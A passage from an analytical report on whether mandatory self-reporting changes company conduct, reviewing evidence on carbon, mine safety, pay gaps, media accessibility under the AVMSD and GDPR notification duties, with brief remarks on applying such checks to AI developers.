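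These experiments would also be difficult to repeat on the largest technology companies, because there are so few. A researcher would need around 130 companies to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as wide as the one between inspections and self-audits in Norway. Only 16 companies signed the Seoul commitments. If a regulator split them into two groups of eight, the Norwegian gap would amount to about four violators in one group and two in the other, a difference that could easily arise by chance. AI developers also read one another's safety documents, so a change in one group would soon influence the other.

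Measurement is a harder problem. The back-checkers in Gujarat measured the same pollutants as the auditors, in the same places and with the same standard procedures, and the law set a limit for each pollutant. Pollution varies from day to day, so a single mismatch proved little, but the researchers had 566 pairs of readings from factories under the old system, which was enough to show that auditors were inventing numbers. No equivalent instrument measures the risk that a platform poses to elections, or that an AI model poses to the public, so two assessors could disagree about such a risk even if both were honest.

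Back-checks are more promising for the factual claims in a report. A regulator could watch a random sample of programmes to see whether they have subtitles. It could also ask an outside laboratory to rerun some of the safety tests an AI developer says it ran, on the same version of the model. This would show whether the developer had reported the results accurately, but people could still disagree about whether those were the right tests and whether the model was safe enough to release.

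## Natural experiments with compulsory disclosure in other industries

The best evidence on whether publishing a report changes a company's conduct comes from natural experiments, in which a law requires some companies to publish and exempts similar ones. Researchers can compare the two groups if they have data on conduct that don't depend on the reports, such as verified emissions, safety inspections or pay records.

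### Difference-in-differences in numbers

Suppose a country makes its factories report their emissions. After the law, the average factory's emissions fall by 15 tonnes a year, from 100 to 85. In a neighbouring country without such a law, they fall by 10, from 120 to 110. If the reporting factories would also have cut 10 tonnes without the law, perhaps because fuel became more expensive, the law accounts for only the remaining 5. Subtracting one group's change from the other's in this way is called difference-in-differences. The groups can start at different levels because the method compares only their changes.

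The result depends heavily on the assumption that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the law. Nobody can observe what the reporting factories would have done without it. Researchers can only check whether the two groups moved together in the years before the law, and that check cannot rule out later events that affect only one group. If a building boom across the border had pushed the factories there up to 125 tonnes, researchers using the same subtraction would attribute a cut of 20 tonnes to the law, even though the reporting factories had behaved no differently.

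The comparison group can be companies in another country, companies just below a size threshold, or companies in places that adopt the law later, as with US states' breach-notification laws. The comparison is more believable when the groups are similar at the start.

### Carbon totals in British annual reports

Since late 2013, British companies listed on major stock exchanges have had to state their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. The rule does not require them to emit less. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compares 24 of these companies with about 100 listed companies in other western EU countries from 2009 to 2018. Its emissions data come from the register of the EU's carbon market instead of the annual reports. Large industrial sites in that market must measure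 their emissions by set methods, and accredited outsiders verify the figures.

The British companies' emissions fell by about 8% relative to the others. Emissions per unit of sales fell by about 10%, so the companies had not simply produced less. The researchers found no clear effect on profit margins, which suggests the cuts were fairly cheap.

This result is surprising because the rule revealed almost nothing new. The register already showed every site's emissions to anyone willing to work out who owned which site, and more than two thirds of the British companies had been giving data to the voluntary Carbon Disclosure Project. Downar and colleagues think a single prominent total acted as a "pillory", exposing companies to customers, employees and investors. Pressure could also have come from inside the companies. Directors must approve the report and can be fined for recklessness, and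 a director who approves the same figure every year may start to ask why it is not falling. The study cannot separate these explanations.

The effect also seems to have faded. The British companies cut their emissions straight away and stayed below the comparison group for about two years, after which the gap closed. An EU reporting directive covered many of the continental companies from 2017, but the gap had started to close before then. The pattern fits the prediction that companies find the easiest improvements first, but also a loss of interest among readers.

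With 24 companies from one country, anything else that affected British industry around 2013 could distort the result. The researchers left out power stations because the UK introduced an extra carbon charge for them that year. They also left out sites that shut down, which makes the estimate conservative, since some owners may have closed dirty plants because of the rule. But they had no data on sites outside Europe and counted only direct emissions, so a factory that turned off its own generator and bought electricity instead would have appeared cleaner. The carbon market also caps total emissions, so one company's unused permits could let another emit more. The rule probably changed the companies' behaviour, but the climate benefit may have been well below 8% of their emissions.

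### One European directive, two answers

The EU's Non-Financial Reporting Directive had much vaguer reporting requirements. From 2017, large companies with more than 500 employees had to describe their policies, risks and results on the environment, staff, human rights and corruption. They could choose their own indicators, and if they had no policy in one of these areas, they could explain why instead. National governments decided whether anyone had to check the reports and set the penalties. In Bulgaria the maximum fine was about €1,500.

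*Corporate environmental performance under the NFRD* (Ernst) compared EU companies with US companies that had no foreign operations, using data from 2010 to 2021. In the main estimate, the directive reduced EU companies' greenhouse gas emissions by about 22% and their waste by about 21%, with no clear change in water use.

The emissions cuts came mostly from companies that pollute little. Finance and health care companies reduced their total emissions significantly, while companies in energy, materials and utilities did not. The average finance company in the data accounted for about 355,000 tonnes a year, including emissions from its electricity and suppliers, so a 22% cut removes roughly 78,000 tonnes. The average energy company accounted for 13.6 million tonnes, so a 1% cut would remove 136,000. Ernst suggests that heavy polluters would need large investments to reduce their emissions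 substantially.

However, the lack of a significant reduction does not rule out an effect. Ernst's estimates for the three dirtiest sectors were falls of 8% to 14%, about as large as the British effect or larger, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. For energy companies' direct emissions, Ernst's sector results show a significant fall of about half, but the discussion of those results says there was no significant change.

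De Villiers, Dumay and colleagues (2025), in *Does mandating corporate social and environmental disclosure improve social and environmental performance?*, studied the same directive and found no improvement relative to US companies. They compared 343 EU and 470 US companies using scores from Refinitiv, which rates businesses on their environmental and social performance. Between 2013 and 2020, the average environmental score rose from 58 to 68 for the EU companies and from 32 to 49 for the US companies, a relative loss of about 7 points for the EU. The full analysis, which adjusts for differences such as company size, gives a loss of 6. Social scores showed no clear difference. Using another agency's ratings, they found no significant difference on either measure.

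Part of the disagreement comes from what the two studies measured. A rating rewards commitments and new technology as well as results, so a company's score can improve much more or less than its emissions do. The US companies also started from a low score and had more room to improve. Ernst's emissions figures are closer to the outcome that matters, but they are less reliable than the verified figures in the British study. Some came from the companies themselves, and where a company published nothing, the data provider estimated its emissions with a model. Ernst adjusted for the average difference between estimated and published figures, but this cannot correct every error.

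The comparison groups differed too. Ernst used only domestic US companies, while de Villiers and colleagues did not exclude multinationals. In a separate test, Ernst found that US companies with EU subsidiaries cut emissions by about 19% relative to domestic ones, and concluded that the directive had influenced companies outside the EU. If so, the directive had partly affected de Villiers and colleagues' comparison group, and they would have underestimated its effect.

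Another possible explanation is that domestic US companies are an unusually poor benchmark. US companies with EU subsidiaries are much larger than domestic ones and may have been improving for other reasons. Ernst also tested Japanese and Swiss companies, which were outside the EU, and found that their environmental performance improved significantly after 2016. Ernst discounts this result because those companies were already on a different path before 2016. But large international companies in general may have been cutting emissions faster than domestic American ones, in which case Ernst's estimate of 22% is too high.

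Results can depend just as much on which European companies are included. Fiechter and colleagues (2022) found that the directive improved companies' social performance even before it took effect. De Villiers and colleagues note that nearly a third of the companies in that study were British, and that the UK passed its own Modern Slavery Act in 2015. When they added British companies to their own data, the effect on social performance became positive, though only weakly significant. Neither they nor Ernst included British companies in their main analyses, so the British companies do not explain why those two studies disagree. The directive may have led to some real improvement, but the evidence depends too much on the choice of measure and comparison group to say how much.

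### Mine safety records in financial reports

Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform of 2010, mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, must include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. As with British carbon emissions, these records were already public elsewhere.

*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners were registered with the SEC, and so were subject to the disclosure rule, with mines whose owners were not. Injuries and citations for safety violations both fell at the mines under the rule. A conference version of the paper puts both falls at about 11%. Woody's commentary, *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, gives about 11% for citations per hour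 of inspection and 13% for injuries.

Government inspectors issue the citations, so a company cannot reduce them by writing a better report. Labour productivity also fell at these mines, as one would expect if managers had slowed work down to make it safer. Better reporting alone would be unlikely to have that effect. Unlike the British carbon cuts, these improvements seem to have had a noticeable cost.

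Investors may have provided the pressure. An earlier version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, found that a company's value fell by 0.39% on average when it disclosed an imminent danger order, which inspectors issue for the most serious hazards. The final version also drew on mutual fund holdings, and Christensen and colleagues concluded that greater investor awareness was a likely explanation. This suggests that where information appears can matter even when it was already public. The main doubt is whether the other mines were a fair comparison, since publicly traded companies may have faced other new pressures at the time.

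### Pay gaps in public and in private

Laws on the gender pay gap provide a more direct test of the effect of publicity, because some countries make companies publish the figures and others keep them inside the company. Since 2018, British companies with at least 250 employees have had to publish the gap between men's and women's average pay every year, on their own websites and on a government one. In *Pay Transparency and Gender Equality*, Blundell, Duchini and colleagues (2024) compared companies with 250 to 300 employees to those with 200 to 249. They measured pay using official earnings data rather than the companies' reports.

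The law reduced the pay gap by 19%, or about 49p an hour from a starting gap of £2.60. It did so by slowing the growth of men's pay by 2.9%, through smaller bonuses and fewer promotions, rather than by raising women's pay. This may not be the improvement that supporters of the law wanted.

The published reports alone, by contrast, would have shown little change in the pay gap. The median gap that companies reported averaged 12% in the first year and between 12% and 13% in later years. Those figures include much larger employers and cannot show what would have happened to pay without the law.

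Between 2011 and 2014, Austria phased in a requirement that companies with more than 150 employees produce a pay report every two years. The reports show men's and women's pay in each occupational group, which is more detail than the British law requires. Employees can read them but may not share them outside the company. *Does Pay Transparency Affect the Gender Wage Gap?* (Gulyas, Seitz and Sinha, 2021) used social security records to compare companies on either side of the 150-employee threshold, and found no effect on men's pay, women's pay or the gap between them.

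Gulyas and colleagues could rule out that the Austrian law had narrowed the gender pay gap by more than 0.4 percentage points. *Wage responses to gender pay gap reporting requirements* (Blundell, 2021), an earlier study of the British law, estimated a narrowing of 1.6 points, at least four times as much. The comparison is rough because the Austrian records give daily pay without the hours worked, while the joint British study measured hourly pay.

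Poor compliance does not seem to explain the Austrian result. In surveys of works councils, which represent employees within a company, nearly all the companies had produced their reports, and 80% of the representatives who answered said their employer was open to measures against the pay gap. The surveys were not representative, but pay did not change, which shows how misleading such answers can be.

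Publicity could explain the difference between the two countries, and some evidence supports this. British companies that reported larger gaps had worse reputations among women and among employees in YouGov surveys. Companies that had spent more on advertising before the law, and so presumably cared more about their public image, seem to have reduced their gaps the most. Blundell and colleagues describe both findings as only suggestive. Companies that advertise heavily may differ in other ways, such as being more profitable or employing more women.

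Evidence from other countries makes the explanation less convincing. Pay gaps narrowed at Canadian universities, where salaries are public, which is consistent with the explanation. But researchers found that the gap also narrowed in Denmark, where the law, like Austria's, gives pay figures to employees and not to the public. There too, the gap narrowed because men's pay grew more slowly. Publicity is therefore not always necessary to narrow the gap. It may strengthen the effect, but four countries with different laws and labour markets are too few to establish that.

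Gulyas and colleagues suggest several other reasons for the Austrian result. Many Austrian women earn less because they work for lower-paying companies, and a confidential report cannot help them find a better-paying one. Pay gaps between men and women in the same occupation at the same company may be too small to provoke a dispute, or employees may lack the bargaining power to win one. Fewer people left their jobs at companies that came under the law, so the reports may have reassured employees that their pay was fair.

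Böheim and Gust's *The Austrian Pay Transparency Law and the Gender Wage Gap* (2021), an independent study of the Austrian law, also found no overall effect. In larger companies, however, the pay of newly hired women rose more than that of newly hired men. These women could not have read the secret reports before they joined, but managers may have seen the figures and made fairer offers, which would slightly support the internal management theory. The result may also have arisen by chance, as can happen when researchers examine several groups of employees.

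### Progress that exists only in reports

Most of these studies measured conduct separately from the companies' own reports, although some of Ernst's data came from the companies and Refinitiv's ratings take company disclosures into account. The US Toxics Release Inventory, the public record of the pollution that factories report each year, shows why a separate measure matters. Its totals fell sharply after publication began, which supporters of disclosure often cite as a success. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the reports with readings from the US Environmental Protection Agency's air monitors. When factories reported large cuts, the monitor readings did not always show similar falls.

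Monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and from businesses too small to report, which can hide a real cut, so a mismatch between a factory's reports and the monitor readings does not prove that the factory misreported. De Marchi and Hamilton therefore tested both sets of numbers against Benford's law, a pattern found in many collections of naturally occurring figures, where about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% begin with a 9. People who invent or guess numbers tend to spread the first digits more evenly. For lead and nitric acid, the monitor readings followed the pattern but the factories' reports did not. Some factories may have used crude estimates rather than false figures, but either way a researcher who relied on the inventory would have overestimated the progress.

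Voluntary promises are harder still to evaluate, because companies choose whether to make them. The US chemical industry's trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes of practice on safety and pollution. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members polluted more than comparable non-members and then improved more slowly.

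This does not prove that joining made companies worse. Companies with a bad record had the most to gain from a better image, and they may also have had the hardest problems to fix. King and Lenox's data came from the same toxic release reports, so if members reported more honestly than non-members, they would have looked worse than they were. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a promise without outside checks or penalties was enough to speed up improvement. Self-selection also affects any comparison between AI companies that sign pledges and those that do not.

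### What goes with larger effects

The clearest effects came from laws that required specific figures, such as a carbon total, a count of safety citations or a pay gap. The EU directive let companies choose what to say, and its effects are disputed. Vague reporting is common where the rules allow it. *Mandatory CSR and Sustainability Reporting* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2019) reports that about half of the companies registered with the SEC give only generic sustainability information in their filings. However, requiring specific figures does not guarantee an effect. Austria's pay reports were more detailed than Britain's and had no effect on pay.

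Disclosure also seems to work better when it is prominent. Carbon emissions fell in Britain and mine safety improved in the United States when companies had to include already public information in documents that directors and investors take seriously. A single figure in an annual report may have much more influence than a new database that few people read.

The link between verification and changed behaviour is less consistent in these cases than in the Gujarat experiment. Outsiders had checked the British companies' site emissions, and inspectors had compiled the mines' citations, so publishing flattering figures would have been risky. But British employers calculate their own pay gaps, and pay still changed even though some employers reported their bonus gaps in the wrong units in the first two years. It may help that a pay gap is simple to calculate and that employees have some idea of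 what it should be.

Companies were also more likely to change when changing was cheap. The British companies cut carbon without a clear loss of profit, and giving men smaller rises saves an employer money. Downar and colleagues found smaller carbon cuts at companies that had more sites, operated in more industries and produced more of their emissions abroad, probably because improvements there are harder to organise. The mines are an exception, since safety improved even though productivity fell.

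These features tend to occur together, so we cannot tell from a handful of laws how much each contributes. The sizes of the effects are also uncertain, partly because of publication bias: journals tend to publish studies that find an effect. The British carbon estimate of 8% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. If the true effect were 3%, a study of this size would usually have missed it, and would have found a significant effect mainly when chance made the effect look larger. Similar studies that found no effect may never have been published.

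Journals will publish null results if they are precise. The *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy* published both Gulyas and colleagues' finding of no effect in Austria and Blundell and colleagues' finding of an effect in Britain. Publication bias is therefore a greater concern for the small carbon study than for the pay studies. Downar and colleagues cite two other studies that found emissions cuts after the same British rule, which makes the direction of the effect more credible. But those two studies relied on self-reported or estimated emissions, and all three depend on one event in one country.

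Imperfect comparison groups are a more serious problem, and they affect some laws much more than others. Comparisons of European companies with American ones gave opposite answers about the same directive. A British company with 260 employees is probably very similar to one with 240, so the British pay study is the best evidence here that a public report can change conduct by itself. But it covers only companies near the reporting threshold, which are far smaller than the platforms and AI developers that now have to report.

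## Progress reports under the Audiovisual Media Services Directive

The Audiovisual Media Services Directive (AVMSD) is useful for studying the effects of periodic reporting because subtitles are easier to count than most of the things technology companies report on. Some European countries set quotas for subtitles, while others only ask companies for reports and plans. Britain sets quotas for television channels and asks streaming services for data. Comparing the two groups gives much weaker evidence than the study of British pay gaps, because channels and streaming services are different businesses.

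### What Article 7 requires

Under Article 7, governments must ensure that broadcasters and streaming services become "continuously and progressively more accessible" to disabled people, usually through subtitles, audio description, sign language and spoken subtitles (an audio version of the subtitle text). The article sets no target, so a service that subtitled 10% of its programmes last year and 11% this year has made the kind of progress it describes. Governments must also encourage companies to write action plans for further improvements.

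These duties date from a 2018 revision of the directive that governments had to write into national law by September 2020. Several governments were late, and the Commission's first report on the revised rules, due in December 2022, came out in January 2024. In the European Commission's *Reporting on the application of Directive 2010/13/EU "Audiovisual Media Services Directive"* (2024), 14 of the 27 member states said that companies had reported to the national regulator, and ten said that companies had drawn up action plans. These are counts of countries, so we cannot tell from them what share of companies in each country filed anything. One government said almost all its companies had a plan, after the regulator wrote a standard one that they could adapt. Companies can quickly produce many plans from a template like that, even if nothing changes on screen.

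Governments also told the Commission that streaming services had become more accessible. This is weak evidence, because the Commission relied mainly on a questionnaire to national authorities, and those authorities depend largely on what companies tell them.

It is also unclear who uses the reports. ERGA, the group that then represented the EU's media regulators, drew on a survey of 23 authorities for its *Report on Accessibility* (2024). Regulators said they had no instructions on what data to send to the Commission and did not know how it had used their first reports. The German and Dutch regulators did not supervise companies' action plans, because they had no clear legal basis for doing so. Slovenia's regulator asked some companies to improve theirs. ERGA suggested a common template and said authorities should consider publishing the results, though some companies were reluctant to share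 all their data.

### British channels and streaming services

Ofcom sets each British channel fixed quotas for subtitles, signing and audio description, based on what the channel can afford and how long it has been required to provide these services. This makes shortfalls easy to see. DMAX missed its audio description quota in 2023, so its owner committed to 15% for the following year, and Ofcom reports that the channel reached 21%.

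All channels met their quotas in 2024 and 2025, but some might have provided as much without quotas. A single figure can also hide a failure. After the broadcasting disruption of autumn 2021, Channel 4 left the satellite platform Freesat out of its main subtitling figure for the year. It reported 85.41% for Freesat separately, and Ofcom opened an investigation into a possible breach on that platform.

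Streaming services' figures have improved a great deal, even though the services have had no quotas. The table covers six of the seven years from 2019 to 2025. The last column counts only services that offered some subtitles, and it excludes Amazon in recent years.

| Year | Respondents offering subtitles | Offering audio description | Offering signing | Programme hours with subtitles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
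| 2019 | 58.1% | 17.4% | 12.8% | 51.2% |
| 2020 | 63.8% | 16.7% | 11.4% | 58.1% |
| 2021 | 71.4% | 27.0% | 12.7% | 66.1% |
| 2023 | 89.1% | 32.1% | 22.6% | 83.3% |
| 2024 | 95.5% | 38.6% | 22.7% | 68.7% (85.9% without Hotstar) |
| 2025 | 88.9% | 40.0% | 28.6% | 85.1% |

Much of the rise may come from changes in who answered, so it is weaker evidence for reporting without quotas than it first appears. Ofcom's percentages fit a group of 63 respondents in 2021, 45 of which offered subtitles, and a group of 44 in 2024, 42 of which did. If these numbers are right, the share with subtitles rose by 24 percentage points while the number with subtitles fell by three. The number without subtitles fell further, from 18 to two. Some of the missing 16 may have added subtitles, but others may have closed, merged or stopped answering.

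A single company can also change the average. Hotstar, which has a very large catalogue, first supplied data for 2024, and the share of hours with subtitles fell from 83.3% to 68.7%. Without Hotstar, it would have risen to 85.9%. Suppose ten services have 1,000 hours each and subtitle 86% of them. If a newcomer then reports 5,000 hours, 34% of them subtitled, the average drops to 68.7% even though none of the ten has removed any subtitles. Ofcom's report for 2025 compares that year's 85.1% with the 85.9% that excludes Hotstar, but the only exclusion it mentions is Amazon, so it is unclear whether the two figures cover the same services.

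Following the same services over time avoids this problem. In 2020 and 2021 Ofcom published audio description figures for individual services, and the average rose from 14.2% to 17.2% of hours. ITV Hub's iPhone and iPad app went from 28.4% to 30.1%. But Disney+ fell from 29.4% to 23.4% on most devices, and the Welsh broadcaster S4C's on-demand service fell from 18.3% to 14.1% on most platforms. These falls do not necessarily mean that the companies described fewer hours, since they may have added programmes faster than they could describe them.

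The reports may not explain the whole improvement, for two other reasons. Ofcom said in its report for 2020 that it required streaming services to submit data twice a year, but it describes the request as voluntary in recent reports, so the duty seems to have changed during the series. Streaming services also had reason to expect quotas. The Digital Economy Act 2017 gave the government power to impose accessibility rules on them, and Ofcom made recommendations for such rules in 2018 and 2021. A company that expected a quota might have started subtitling early even if nobody had asked it for data.

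Progress has also been much greater on subtitles than on audio description or signing. In 2025, services that offered audio description had it on 21.7% of their hours, and those that offered signing had it on 3.8%. If all services had catalogues of the same size, about three quarters of all hours would have had subtitles, 9% audio description and 1% signing. Companies say that cost is a major obstacle, especially when they buy programmes that come without subtitle or audio description files. This pattern fits the prediction that reporting without a penalty leads mainly to the cheaper improvements.

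The Media Act 2024 will add quotas for subtitles, audio description and signing on what it calls Tier 1 services, which will also have to tell audiences about these features and report on their quality. Tier 1 covers the most watched streaming services and those that public service broadcasters other than the BBC use to fulfil their public duties. Ofcom has proposed applying the new code for these services to the BBC too. It was still consulting on the details in mid-2026.

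The new quotas will allow a better test than any so far, because smaller services will not have to meet them. Researchers could compare changes in services with and without quotas if Ofcom collects data from the same services before and after the quotas begin. The result will not be conclusive, because the two groups will differ in size and wealth. Audio description and signing should be the most informative measures, since many large services already subtitle nearly everything.

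### Germany and Luxembourg

Many EU countries also rely on reporting without quotas. The European Union of the Deaf's *Joint call to the European Commission to advance accessibility* (2026), co-signed by four other disability organisations, lists 16 EU countries with quotas, and Germany and Luxembourg are not among them. The Commission counted 13 in its report, so the number is uncertain.

German law requires private broadcasters and streaming services to report every three years and publish action plans, and the regulators also run a yearly survey. *Media regulators publish 2025 accessibility monitoring report* (Schmitz-Berndt, 2026) describes the latest results. The survey was voluntary in 2025, and 146 of the 211 companies answered. The ProSiebenSat.1 group raised the share of its television programmes with subtitles from 41% to 45.9%. The share also rose on RTL's channels, to 26.6%, and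 on its streaming service RTL+, from 10% to 18%.

These figures are more informative than the British averages because they follow the same companies from year to year. They do not show that reporting caused the gains, because the European Accessibility Act, a separate law on products and services, began to apply in 2025, and AI has made subtitling cheaper. The gains are also modest. At its 2025 pace, ProSiebenSat.1 would take another 11 years to subtitle everything.

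A quota would have helped only if it had been higher than what companies were already doing. Poland requires private broadcasters to make 30% of their programming accessible, according to *AVMSD Implementation in Europe* (2024), a survey by the European Federation of Hard of Hearing People (EFHOH). If subtitles alone counted, RTL's channels would just miss that level and ProSiebenSat.1's would easily exceed it, so the same quota in Germany might have had little effect on ProSiebenSat.1. The regulator in French-speaking Belgium sets targets of up to 95%, which would require very large changes from both groups.

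Accessibility varies most among the companies with the least to report. Among 123 small German broadcasters, about 55% offered some subtitles and 10% offered audio description. Disney Channel subtitled 4% of its television programmes, and Nickelodeon offered nothing accessible. In Britain, Nickelodeon's on-demand service had audio description on nearly 10% of its content in 2021. British quotas for channels may partly explain this, because companies can reuse audio description made for television on demand. But quotas are not always necessary, since Amazon Prime Video subtitled 99% of its content in Germany without one.

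In Luxembourg, accessibility seems to have fallen as reporting increased, although a change in method accounts for nearly a third of the recorded fall. *Accessibility of Audiovisual Media Services in Luxembourg*, by the national regulator ALIA, found that 46.6% of services had at least one accessibility measure in 2022 and 30.8% did in 2025. For 2022, ALIA divided the 146 services with a measure by the 313 that gave valid answers. For 2025, it divided 120 services by all 390 it had identified, although only 336 had supplied enough information. Dividing by 336 gives 35.7%.

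ALIA attributes the drop mainly to market turnover. Some services with subtitles or other measures closed, and many new ones had none. It concludes that accessibility has remained "broadly stable". This is plausible, because companies such as Sky, ITV and RTL reported raising subtitles to nearly 100% on their main channels. ALIA could test the explanation by comparing only the services that existed in both years, which should show no decline if turnover is the cause. But viewers can lose access even if no company cuts its accessibility measures, and a duty that relies on gradual progress does little about new services that launch without any.

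Luxembourg's regulator, ALIA, says that binding obligations with sanctions would compel companies to comply and speed up improvement. It still prefers guidelines and dialogue, because most services under its authority broadcast to other countries. Under the directive's country-of-origin principle, a service generally follows the rules of the country where it is established, even if its viewers live elsewhere. ALIA says it would have to apply stricter rules to all its services equally, which would be disproportionate for a channel with no audience in Luxembourg. Viewers in other countries may therefore depend on a regulator that sees little reason to impose a quota for their benefit.

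### What regulators count and what viewers receive

Disability organisations are more critical of the directive than governments are, though they do not dismiss it. The European Disability Forum's *Audiovisual Media Services Directive* (2026) says the directive has had a positive impact but criticises its lack of targets, deadlines and quality standards. The joint call is harsher and says the rules "have failed to produce the desired effect". It quotes a UN committee that similarly criticised the directive's lack of targets in 2025. The European Blind Union (2025) complains that audio description is still not widely available.

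Both sides have reasons to favour their own account, since governments and regulators are describing a system they run and disability organisations are campaigning for stricter rules. But they agree on more than their conclusions suggest. EFHOH accepts that the quantity of subtitling has increased in some countries, and most of the regulators in ERGA's survey admit that they do not systematically check quality. The number of subtitled hours can therefore rise while viewers still struggle to follow the programmes. In France, for example, subtitles on live programmes are allowed to lag by up to ten seconds, and a French respondent told EFHOH that even this limit is "not seriously enforced".

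Slovenian law, for example, requires three-year plans and regular reports, and the regulator has given companies a form for them. A Slovenian respondent to EFHOH's survey said that television had become more accessible, but EFHOH says that a lack of performance indicators has limited measurable progress. EFHOH also reports that subtitles on international streaming services are often unavailable in Slovenian. Such a service could accurately report that nearly all its programmes have subtitles, even though a deaf viewer who reads only Slovenian couldn't use them. The survey had only 12 respondents, so it is better evidence of what kinds of problem exist than of how common they are.

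The European Union of the Deaf's *Report on the implementation of the Audiovisual Media Services Directive* (2025) compares rules more directly. The organisation asked national deaf associations in 22 countries whether the main public channel's daily news had sign language interpretation. Sixteen said always, three sometimes and three rarely. According to the report, countries where the answer was "always" had rules specifically for signing, such as a minimum number of hours or a requirement to sign the news. Those where it was "sometimes" had no measurable target or let broadcasters choose between subtitles and signing, and those where it was "rarely" had no measures for signing.

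This supports targets, but the pattern is less clear for quotas in general. Of the 20 EU countries in the survey, 13 are on the joint call's list of countries with quotas. Associations answered "always" in ten of those 13 and in four of the other seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few countries. Many of the quotas cover subtitles rather than signing, which may explain why France, Lithuania and Malta have quotas but only sometimes sign the news. If so, a quota improves the service it covers but may do nothing for deaf people who need a different one. Countries that care more about accessibility may also be more likely both to pass signing rules and to sign the news, in which case the rules have less effect than the comparison suggests.

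Even a specific rule can lead to less accessible television than its text suggests. In Denmark, the state pays the extra cost of making emergency information accessible, which the European Union of the Deaf describes as good practice. Yet the Danish deaf association said that emergency announcements rarely include sign language. Readers would not have learned this from a company's report or a summary of the law.

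Some regulators check what viewers receive. In French-speaking Belgium, the regulator examines samples of programmes at least once a year, and a panel of visually impaired people assesses the audio description. These checks are closer to verification than anything in Article 7. Other countries could copy them with few resources, because programmes are much easier to sample than a company's internal conduct.

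### Quotas for European works

The directive has a separate reporting system for European works, which are broadly films and programmes made in Europe. Under Article 16, broadcasters must, where practicable, give European works more than half of their airtime, excluding categories such as news, sport and advertising. Under Article 13, European works must make up at least 30% of a streaming service's catalogue. Governments report to the Commission on both rules every two years, using figures that companies report about themselves. For streaming services, the Commission must also draw on an independent study.

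The reports on European works have a firmer basis than the accessibility reports. In 2020 the Commission published guidelines on how to calculate the share of European works in a catalogue, whereas regulators told ERGA that they had no instructions on what accessibility data to send. Companies and governments also know what result they have to reach for European works.

The share can still rise without benefiting European film-makers. Suppose a service has 1,000 titles, of which 250 are European. It can reach 30% by adding 72 European titles, or by removing 167 non-European titles and adding no European ones. The share also doesn't measure whether anyone watches the films, though a separate duty to give European works a prominent place in the catalogue is meant to encourage viewing.

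The European Media Board, which succeeded ERGA, says in *The Media Board presents its suggestions for a revision of the AVMSD* (2026) that the quotas for European works have proved effective. Its members are the regulators who apply those quotas, so its opinion is informed but not independent. Even a clear rise in the share of European works would not separate the effect of reporting from that of the quotas, and national rules that make streaming services help finance European productions could also contribute. The Board wants to collect the data on European works in a database run by the European Audiovisual Observatory, a research body in Strasbourg. That could make the figures easier to check, since regulators would not have to rely on each company's own list of which titles count as European.

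### The postponed revision

The Commission must evaluate the whole directive by 19 December 2026 and, where appropriate, propose changes. In November 2025 it planned to update the rules in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Evaluating the AVMSD*, slides by Commission official Di Giovanni Bezzi (2025). It opened a public consultation on 10 February 2026 (Agence Europe, *European Commission launches consultation to assess impact of Audiovisual Media Services Directive*, 2026). On 23 November, however, a Commission vice-president announced that the revision would not come until the first quarter of 2027, according to the French trade publication Satellifacts (*Directive SMA*, 2026).

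Accessibility has not been prominent in the review. The European Blind Union pointed out that the Commission's call for evidence did not list Article 7 among the problems to solve. The Media Board's summary of its proposals covers podcasts, influencers, advertising and European works, but not access for disabled people. In May 2026, selected representatives of the audiovisual sector broadly agreed at a Commission meeting that the directive had been successful (European Commission, 2026). Their view is compatible with the complaints about accessibility because it concerned the directive's contribution to the EU's internal market.

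Two weeks after that meeting, the five disability organisations jointly called for regular monitoring, sanctions, and quotas with deadlines in every member state for public broadcasters, private broadcasters and streaming services. The European Disability Forum wants to keep the reporting duty and extend it to companies' action plans, their contact points for complaints and the accessibility of emergency information. The European Parliament and national governments would have to agree to any such change, and governments would then need time to pass it into national law. Last time, they had almost two years to do this, and several still missed the deadline.

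## Registers, records and breach notices under the GDPR

The 1995 Data Protection Directive required organisations to notify their national data protection authority before they processed personal data by computer. The GDPR ended this very broad self-reporting duty in 2018. It relies instead on documents that organisations mostly keep to themselves and on notices of data breaches. The EU is now deciding whether to cut back the breach notices too.

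### The abolished notification duty

Article 18, as reproduced by the legal information service Better Regulation, applied the duty to any "wholly or partly automatic processing operation". Governments could grant exemptions only in certain cases, such as processing that was unlikely to harm anyone. A company setting up a customer database would typically tell the authority why it wanted the data, what kinds of data it would hold, who would receive them and, in general terms, how it would protect them. Some countries required this once and others every year.

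The Article 29 Working Party's *Advice paper on notification* (2011) describes how 25 data protection authorities used notification forms. The Working Party was the EU body that represented these authorities. They most often used the forms to prepare inspections and audits, to contact organisations and to inform the public. Six authorities found all the information useful and four found none of it useful. Some said the descriptions of security were the least useful part, although better security conduct would matter a great deal. The entries were often so vague that authorities had to ask for more information.

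Readers of the notification registers probably put little pressure on organisations. Most countries let the public consult the register, but many authorities kept no figures on how often anyone did. Those that kept figures could not separate use by the public from use by their own staff. The Working Party concluded that individuals would learn more from privacy notices that came directly from the organisation.

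The Working Party thought the duty had some effect inside organisations. To fill in the form, companies had to find out what personal data they held, which is an important first step towards protecting it. But they often forgot about the form until they had to renew it or their processing changed significantly. These were the authorities' impressions, and the Working Party did not compare companies that filed with companies that were exempt.

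Some authorities had a financial reason to value the notification duty. Eight countries charged fees for notification, ranging from about €23 to €599, and these fees covered at least one authority's entire budget. A reporting duty can therefore benefit a regulator financially even if it does nothing for the public.

Companies that operated in several countries had to deal with a different system in each. A RAND Corporation review for the British regulator criticised the resulting costs, according to the law firm Proskauer's *New Report Finds Much Room for Improvement in EU Data Protection Law* (2009). EU lawmakers justified ending the duty on the grounds that it was a burden and "did not in all cases contribute to improving the protection of personal data" (GDPR.eu, *Recital 89 Elimination of the general reporting requirement*). This wording leaves open the possibility that the duty helped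 in some cases.

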